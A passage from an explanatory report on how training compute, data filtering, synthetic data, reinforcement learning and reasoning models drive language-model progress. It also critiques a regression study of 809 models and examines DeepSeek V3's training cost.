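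Much of the improvement in public collections comes from filtering, which may matter less for large models. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They applied five filters, the loosest keeping half of the text and the strictest 2 per cent. Then they trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as helped, and measured the loss on three other collections.

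A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on four of the five filtered versions, and it seemed unlikely to catch up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered text beat those trained on any of the five after enough training. Filtering removes some useful text along with the junk, and a model trained on what remains has to repeat it sooner. A large model also seems able to learn from junk without forgetting or confusing better material. When Mohri and colleagues added more web pages with each page's words shuffled, their 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them, except when shuffled text outweighed normal text eight to one, and that run was still improving when it ended.

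The title of the paper alludes to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods that use more compute tend to beat human ingenuity in the end. But the larger the sample, the more training unfiltered text needs before it beats filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to an archive of 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text will beat RefinedWeb, one of the filtered versions, at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs. They put the largest training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, or 2,000 times less. The prediction is very uncertain, because the archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample.

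Until then, filtering should still help, but a developer with more compute will want a looser filter. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strict filters behind DCLM and a similar collection remove 90 per cent of the data. That makes those collections less suitable for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens.

Patel and Han likewise suspect that better data help large models less. However, the gain could also grow with compute, because their baseline dataset, OpenWebText, is too small for large runs. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with $10^{19}$ FLOPs should use about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. With $10^{22}$ FLOPs it should use about 184 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. The size of newer collections is therefore of little use in the experiment but essential in a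 large run. Nobody has run the grid at a large enough scale to show which effect is stronger, and so whether the total gain from data rises or falls with compute.

### Who can use better data, and who can make it

Anyone can download the public collections that produced the 12-fold gain. A developer with a few chips gets the full benefit of the filtering, and may gain more from it than a large developer.

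Making new data takes more compute, especially when a model generates it. Generating a token takes 2 FLOPs per parameter and training on one takes 6, so generation uses less compute than training unless the generator has more than three times as many parameters as the model being trained.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a small generator is often enough. They had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. This table gives the average benchmark scores for the maths problems, with generators from Google's Gemma 3 family:

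| Size of the model trained on the text | 270-million generator | 1-billion generator | 12-billion generator | 27-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Generators with more than 1 billion parameters brought little or no consistent benefit, although a more complicated rewriting task worked better with 4 billion. The team then used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours. The FLOP formula and the chip speed used earlier give an estimate of under 1,000 hours for that much text, but the formula leaves out reading the source pages, and a model that writes one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. At roughly 3 dollars per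 chip-hour, the rate implied by the cost of training nanochat, FinePhrase cost about 45,000 dollars to generate. Many organisations could afford that, and anyone can use the collection for free.

Rewriting a page is easier than producing reasoning that the page does not contain. To build its synthetic collection, SYNTH, Pleias generated examples with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and trained smaller models on them. Those models then wrote almost 80 billion tokens, based mainly on Wikipedia articles. The final collection took 6,145 of the project's 16,044 H100-hours, not counting the calls to Gemini. In Pleias's tests, a model trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. But SYNTH came near the bottom of the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, scoring 10.0 against DCLM's 13.8, so its advantage depends heavily on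 how the model is trained and tested.

Generating text takes a smaller share of total compute as the trained model grows, because training a larger model on each token takes more compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that also trains the generator by reinforcement learning. Training the generator and producing the text took 26.7 per cent of all chip-hours for a model with 400 million parameters, and 19.2 per cent for one with 1.1 billion.

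Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or the leading laboratories' private data. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a June 2026 essay, Patel argues that these laboratories now improve their models mainly by paying experts to demonstrate skills and by using compute to find good solutions for the models to learn from. Public datasets contain little of this material, though laboratories behind the leaders can recover some of it by distillation.

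Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that better data will take even more compute to produce. Past improvements mostly came from extracting the best of what people had already written or built. To get training examples better than any human's, a developer would have to let a model think for a long time about each one. Forethought believes this is possible, since models can already learn from problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. But a small developer could no longer get the same improvement by filtering the web more carefully. It would need either the compute to produce such examples or access to examples made by someone else.

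## Reasoning models: compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining, the main training run on text. The model can produce its own training material during RL if a program can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Most of the estimates discussed so far leave out the compute used for RL and for writing out the working for each question.

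### Learning from attempts

RL starts from a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the size of the push depends on how an attempt's reward $r_i$ compares with the others for the same problem:

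$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study done largely at Meta, typically used 48 problems with 16 attempts each for each parameter update. An attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, so one update could require generating about 11 million tokens to get 768 right-or-wrong verdicts, whereas pretraining corrects the model on every token. The team assigned 64 of the 80 chips in a run to generating attempts and 16 to training on them. As with synthetic text, generating one token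 at a time uses the chips inefficiently.

Training problems run out more slowly than compute because they can be reused. Khatri's team scaled up training by repeatedly going through the same set of about 53,000 problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that a model could train on the same maths problems 25 times without doing significantly worse than with fresh ones, but that 100 times was too many.

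Besides compute, AI companies pay for data. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that spending on data at OpenAI and Anthropic is in the billions of dollars, including practice environments for RL. A second model that judges the intermediate steps of each attempt gives more feedback than a check of the final answer, but running it takes additional compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts as a separate part of the compute budget.

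### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on RL, $R_0$ the pass rate at the start and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total improvement, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

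Reaching a share $s$ of the total improvement takes

$$C = C_{\text{mid}} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/B}$$

For the team's best recipe, $B$ was about 2, so it would get 90 per cent of the possible improvement with three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 per cent with ten times. Far above the midpoint, the remaining distance to the ceiling follows a power law in compute, and $B$ plays the same role as the scaling exponent $p$ in pretraining. With $B = 2$, halving that distance takes 1.4 times the compute. Halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes about 50 times the compute, by the corrected Chinchilla formula. Pass rate and loss are different quantities, but the contrast shows how soon an RL run can get nearly all the improvement its recipe allows.

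Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law from the outset. When they fitted it to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the points below 5,000 hours, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 both times, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

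### Raising the ceiling or climbing faster

The team tested common design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer training objectives (CISPO or GSPO) instead of DAPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
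| More problems in each batch | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing attempts continuously while training goes on | Faster climb, similar ceiling |
| Different ways of normalising the rewards | Little difference |

The extra precision helps because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that train on them run different software. Small rounding differences make the two compute different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to this mismatch.

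The two kinds of choice are less distinct than they appear in the table. After combining the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, the team reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting runs, including those without the extra precision or the new objective, reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. So a choice that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a strong one. The extra precision still helped when the team applied ScaleRL to a larger mixture-of-experts model.

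A higher ceiling can't be expressed as a single compute-equivalent gain, because the gain depends on the target pass rate. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30, with $B = 2$ and the same midpoint, but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. The better recipe needs 1.3 times less compute to reach 0.40, 2.3 times less to reach 0.50 and 4.4 times less to reach 0.515. At 0.52 the gain is infinite, because the weaker recipe never reaches it. This is an extreme form of scale-dependence, and a developer who stopped at 0.40 would hardly notice it. Larger batches and longer attempts are even easier to misjudge, because they look like mistakes in a short run.

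### How early can a developer read the curve?

Khatri's main practical claim is that the early part of a run predicts the rest. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its largest run and closely predicted the next 50,000. It also extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 for the larger model, and from 8,000 to 16,000 for the tests of individual choices.

These forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three within one run, which is much less ambitious than pretraining extrapolations from small models to large ones. They are also expensive. The fits generally ignore the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and an initial test of a single choice took 3,500 to 4,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost over 1.2 million dollars at the earlier rate of 3 dollars an hour, and the chips were newer than the H100. Khatri and colleagues say that dependence on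 such large experiments sidelines most academic researchers. Their method makes comparing recipes cheaper, but not many universities could afford it.

Later work supports the forecasts more than it supports the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for maths and for the average score but shaky for coding and planning. Khatri's test problems came from the same collection as the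 training problems, which makes prediction easier.

Tan and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the error rate closely fit a power law, which also has no ceiling. A short stretch of an S-curve is nearly straight, so these results do not rule out a ceiling further on. But they mean a developer can't count on finding one from a short run.

### A tenfold gain, paid for with longer answers

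In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed the gains from reasoning training as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they treated as its reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the gains were equivalent to between 1 and 100 times as much compute, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than the models they were compared with.

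The gain depends on how long the models think. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on "extended thinking" multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute the gain roughly equally to the training and the extra thinking, which would mean each contributed a factor of about 3.

A rough calculation shows when a reasoning model would use more compute in total than a larger model without reasoning. Suppose a developer can improve a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, by the same amount either through reasoning, with 30 times as many tokens per answer and 20 per cent more training compute, or through ten times the pretraining compute. By the Chinchilla rule, the second option would produce a model with about 3.2 times the parameters, which would use 3.2 times as much compute per token. Reasoning saves $8.8 \times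 6ND$ FLOPs in training but uses an extra $2N \times (30 - 3.2)$ FLOPs for every token of an ordinary answer. The extra compute cancels the saving once the answers, counted at their length without reasoning, total about $D$ tokens, the size of the original training set. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla, that is about 2.8 billion answers of 500 tokens each. A popular model could pass that point, though its developer can limit the extra compute by reserving long reasoning for hard questions.

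The tenfold figure is rough because Ho and Berg had few data points, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements between the models. They claim in their title that reasoning was as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. That fits poorly with the gain in the hundreds that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the transformer at 2023 budgets. The gain from reasoning also varies by subject. About 10 per cent of Ho and Berg's benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning seemed to do little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken. Maths gained most, perhaps because its answers are easy to check.

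### Do larger models gain more?

One reason to expect that they do is that RL can only reinforce successes that occur. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6 per cent, so nearly all the compute used on that problem is wasted.

The experiments mostly fit this. Khatri's larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. Tan and colleagues found that the error rate fell faster with compute in larger models, although this advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With the same compute, their 72-billion-parameter model initially did worse than the 32-billion-parameter one, which could complete more training steps.

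Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closest to a controlled test. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, then trained them by RL on puzzles. The more games a model had seen in pretraining, the more each tenfold increase in RL compute raised its pass rate, and this gain grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A maths model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew.

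Even this does not establish that the compute-equivalent gain rises with scale. Suppose RL adds 10 points to a small model's score and 20 to a large one's. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have added 5 points to the small model and 10 to the large one, RL is equivalent to 100 times the pretraining compute for both. Testing whether the gain rises would require comparing RL with extra pretraining at many model sizes, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for language models. Ho and Berg's pairs were all large commercial models.

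RL can also improve a model on tasks where it rarely succeeds at first. After RL, the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on maths succeeded in 9.9 per cent of single attempts at a planning task called BoxNet, up from 3.8 per cent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

In maths, RL more often raised the success rate for single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found little change over 16 attempts in their larger chess models. In such cases RL mainly saves inference compute, because the model solves on the first attempt problems that previously took many. This is valuable if the user can't tell which attempt is right. If a program can check the answers, the user can instead run more attempts.

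### Buying attempts at unsolved problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published results from a test that allows such checking. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered important and hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to 300 dollars and 72 hours.

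A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At this budget, access to the newest model mattered more than money. Epoch AI made more expensive attempts only with Astra, so it is unknown whether a larger budget could make up for a weaker model.

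Across all its attempts, Astra reportedly solved 5 conjectures, at a total cost of more than 220,000 dollars:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first is a question about sets of whole numbers that Erdős posed in 1931. Astra found that his conjecture was false.

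The 14 successful attempts together cost about 4,600 dollars, or 2 per cent of the total, and the rest went on failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that a solution costs roughly 10,000 dollars on average at the benchmark's budget and success rate, which is cheap for an important result. But a mathematician can't buy the solution to a particular conjecture for that price, because success varied by problem. Astra solved two of the problems in every attempt, while 172 attempts at 56 others all failed.

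The increase from 2 to 5 solved problems doesn't show how solutions scale with budget, because the extra attempts differed in their set-up and in how often Astra tried each problem, as well as having ten times the budget. The results for problem 548 even suggest that repetition mattered as much as a larger budget. Astra failed to solve it in the benchmark run, where failed attempts spent 545 to 572 dollars each, but solved it in another attempt for 363. The failed attempts spent that much because Epoch AI had metered Astra at an older model's prices, about half the real ones. Astra also solved problem 1 in the benchmark run for 405 dollars, but the official score leaves this out because it exceeds the limit.

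Requiring a formal proof also makes the scores hard to interpret as a measure of mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may have produced correct ideas that it could not formalise within its budget.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclose little about how much inference compute their best mathematical results take, so outsiders can't tell how much such results are due to better models and how much to more compute.

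Inference is a cheap first step in getting access to compute, since a few hundred dollars pays for a serious attempt at a research problem. But customers can use only the models that developers choose to sell, at the developers' prices, and they get at most an answer to their question. A developer that runs the same attempts during reinforcement learning can train the model on the successful ones, then use the improved model for every later question.

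## What separates the best models: a study of 809 language models

A model can outperform its rivals because it was trained with more compute, because it came out later and uses newer public methods, or because its developer has methods or data of its own. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals. They find that methods matter much more among less capable models.

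### Turning scores into compute

The study measures performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. Scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so they can't rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute forever. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score $y$ into log-odds, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, which have no upper limit, and fit

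$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $C_i$ is the training compute of model $i$, calculated as $6ND$. The period effect $\delta_t$ is the average advantage of models from period $t$ over those from the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The developer effect $\nu_j$ is the average advantage of developer $j$'s models over those of small developers. Ten large developers each have their own effect, and the rest share three effects, assigned by the average compute of their models. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is how much better or worse a model did than predicted from its compute, date and developer. The study treats it as the model's own efficiency, but it also includes any error in the model's compute or score.

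The slope $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.79}$, or 2.2. A model that scored 50 per cent, with odds of 1 to 1, would then score about 69 per cent. A model that scored 10 per cent would rise to 20, and one that scored 90 would rise to 95.

Dividing any of the other effects by the slope converts it into a compute-equivalent gain:

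$$M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c}$$

The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly a 3.5-fold gain a year, in line with several of the earlier estimates. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so by this measure all the shared progress came before mid-2024.

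Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar lull with a different method. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of openly available models exceed, rather than the average score. They fitted this curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. For MMLU-Pro, curves fitted to models from before July 2024 and to models from later that year still held in the following quarters. For maths, newer models kept exceeding the curve, mostly those with the most compute.

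### Two comparisons, one equation

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, by the Shapley method that Ho and colleagues used. Developer effects account for about 14 per cent, and 47 per cent remains unexplained. After adjusting for compute and date, a large developer's models still differ widely from one another. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency scores as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute.

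The claim about the frontier rests on a comparison of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The claim about smaller models rests on a comparison of Google's Flan UL2, the first model to score at least 15 per cent, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a large developer to reach that score.

| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
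|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | $10^{23.9}$ to $10^{27.6}$ | $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ |
| Change in log-odds due to compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Due to shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Due to the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Due to the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes 0.7 in both columns. It looks small in the first column because compute rose 5,000-fold, and large in the second because compute fell 50-fold while the score hardly changed. So even if methods improve equally everywhere, compute can be the main driver of progress at the frontier and efficiency the main driver below it. Frontier developers combine better methods with much more compute, while makers of small models use those methods to reach similar scores with less compute.

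The second result is partly true by construction. If a model gets the same score with less compute, something other than compute has to account for it in the equation. The size of the fall also depends on how many models are compared to find the smallest. Including those from small developers raises it from 50-fold to nearly 8,000-fold. Because individual models vary so much, a search through hundreds of them will turn up a few that did exceptionally well for their compute, whether through skill, luck or a mistake in the data.

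The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to interpret. It is compute's share of a model's whole score in log-odds (77 per cent for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5), not its share of the improvement between the two models. This share depends on the starting point chosen for compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Counting from $10^{18}$ FLOPs reproduces both published figures, while counting from $10^{22}$ gives 52 and 81 per cent. The changes in the table don't depend on the starting point, and they support the study's claim even more strongly, since compute alone accounts for more than the entire improvement.

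Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute's share at the frontier was 75 per cent at the start and 73 per cent at the end. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times in the first analysis, and the spread between a developer's models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Some developers may have worked specifically on maths, which would make both numbers larger.

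### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

The frontier result depends heavily on the compute of closed models, which developers rarely disclose. For 16 models, the study took estimates of size and training data from *Models Table*, a public list on LifeArchitect.ai. For mixture-of-experts models, that list gives the total parameter count, including experts that are idle for any given token, so using that count in $6ND$ overstates the compute.

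The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at $10^{27.6}$ FLOPs, or about $4 \times 10^{27}$. Epoch AI's estimate is $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, about 60 times less, but it was inferred from the model's benchmark scores, so it is a poor check on how scores depend on compute. Estimating compute from the hardware is a better check. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the chip speed used earlier, that comes to between $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ and $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, still 6 to 26 times less than the study's figure.

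The slope is uncertain too. When the study split the large developers' 122 models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and only 0.47 for the larger half. Multiplying each slope by the growth in compute shows how much of the 2.5-point rise compute explains:

| Slope | GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOPs) | Rise due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79, all models | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.9 |
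| 0.79, all models | $1.5$ to $7 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 0.47, larger models | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.7 |
| 0.47, larger models | $1.5$ to $7 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.1 to 1.4 |

The last row is probably too low, because if the study overestimates the compute of the very largest models, it also underestimates the slope among them. But in three of the four rows, compute no longer explains the whole improvement, and shared progress matters more than it seemed. In the regression on the larger models, the last period's effect is equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute.

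Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models, which should have made the frontier result more secure but instead weakens it. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with a score of 73.2 per cent. Compute contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, but the published contributions add up to only 1.2, so the table must contain an error. A bigger problem is that the study puts DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at $10^{25.8}$ FLOPs, while Epoch AI leaves it off its list of models that used more than $10^{25}$. If it used $10^{25}$ or less, compute contributed at most 0.9, under half of the rise.

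Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point. OpenAI's GPT-4 was much more capable and came out in March 2023, within the first period, so the study's data for that period evidently don't include it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, nearly 30 times as much as Llama 2 70B. By the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5 took 7 to 33 times as much compute as GPT-4, a large increase for two years but far less than 5,000-fold.

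### Why Microsoft ranks far above DeepSeek

The developer effects, converted into compute, give a surprising ranking. Nvidia comes first, with a factor of about 61 over small developers, followed by Microsoft with 60.5. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, gets about 23, xAI 13, OpenAI 10, Anthropic 9, Alibaba's Qwen team 7, Google 6 and Meta 5. DeepSeek is last with 2.3, despite its reputation for doing a lot with little compute.

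The study counts teacher models, the stronger models used in distillation, as part of a developer's "secret sauce". Nvidia's Minitron models show how much a teacher can contribute. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues started from Nemotron-4 15B, a trained model with 15.6 billion parameters. They ran about a thousand text samples through it to find the parts that mattered least, removed them, and trained the remainder on 94 billion tokens to reproduce the original model's probabilities for each next token. Minitron 8B scored 63.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 54.7 per cent for an earlier Nvidia model of about the same size that was trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens.

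By the $6ND$ formula, training Minitron 8B took about 41 times less compute than training the earlier model. In a short trial with 1.8 billion tokens, the best cut-down model reached a loss of 2.05, while a model of the same size trained from scratch reached 3.95. So most of Minitron's capability came from the parameters it inherited.

The formula leaves out the compute that went into those parameters. Training Minitron 4B itself, the end point of the 50-fold fall, took about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. Running the 15-billion-parameter teacher over the same tokens took slightly more, about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$. Training that teacher had taken $7.5 \times 10^{23}$, six times as much as training Flan UL2.

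Synthetic data probably explains part of Microsoft's position in a similar way. Microsoft trained its best-known small models, the Phi series, partly on text generated by larger models, and $6ND$ leaves out the compute used to train those larger models and generate the text. The text also resembles textbooks and exercises, which should help on an exam like MMLU-Pro. The regression can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't include how much synthetic data each model used.

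Two other causes, model size and the way the study counts experts, have nothing to do with synthetic data. Among the smaller half of the large developers' models, Microsoft is about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among the larger half the two differ by only a factor of 1.3. If the study overstates the compute of all DeepSeek's models as much as it seems to for DeepSeek-V3, by a factor of at least 6, DeepSeek's corrected efficiency factor would be at least 14 instead of 2.3. The real correction is probably smaller, because DeepSeek has also released models without experts.

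The ranking is also less certain than the published margins of error suggest. The calculation groups errors by developer, and each large developer's errors add up to zero, so the margins don't reflect how much its models differ from one another. Even by those margins, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't clearly different from small developers. The study is good evidence that some developers make unusually efficient small models, but not that Microsoft's methods are 26 times better than DeepSeek's.

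### Does leadership require the most compute?

The estimated effect of compute may include the effects of the larger staff, better data and extra experiments that usually come with it. Whitfill raised the same objection to the earlier estimates. The developer effects reduce this problem by removing any advantage that a large developer has in all its models. But each effect is constant over the whole period, so if OpenAI's own methods improved faster than everyone else's while its models grew, the difference could be counted as an effect of compute. Most of the sample, 687 models, comes from developers without an effect of their own.

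The regression also assumes that better methods help equally at every budget, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important ones don't. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the slope change over time, and it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The increase is smaller than its margin of error, so the data are consistent with both a constant slope and a considerable shift in favour of developers with more compute.

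Training compute also became a worse predictor of which models lead once reasoning models arrived. The study excludes ten of them for lack of data on the compute they use to answer. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although compute remains the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with a smaller training run because OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

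GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training grew from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to a projected 9 billion in 2025. This supports a weaker version of the study's conclusion, that a developer needs a great deal of compute to stay at the frontier but that the developer with the largest training run does not necessarily have the best model. A lead in methods may not last long. Epoch AI points out that researchers change jobs and that rivals can reconstruct a breakthrough from public information.

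How much compute a challenger needs also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more open models, released up to March 2026, and found that their earlier curves still marked the upper limit of performance on most tests, with maths the main exception. They estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now score about 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where larger models keep a clear advantage. Broad factual knowledge seems to need a large model, but a small one can learn to solve competition maths problems. Small models can still take a lot of compute to train, and the rise in maths scores came mainly from models with large training budgets.

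## DeepSeek and other developers that follow the frontier with less compute

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its reasoning model R1 came close to the best American models at a reported fraction of the cost. It publishes the parameters of its models, which makes them "open-weight", along with long technical reports. Those reports show in unusual detail how a developer can compete with much less compute than the leaders. (DeepSeek came last in the regression on 809 models, but probably because the study overcounted its compute.)

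### What V3 cost, and what the figure leaves out

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With only the active parameters counted, $6ND$ gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

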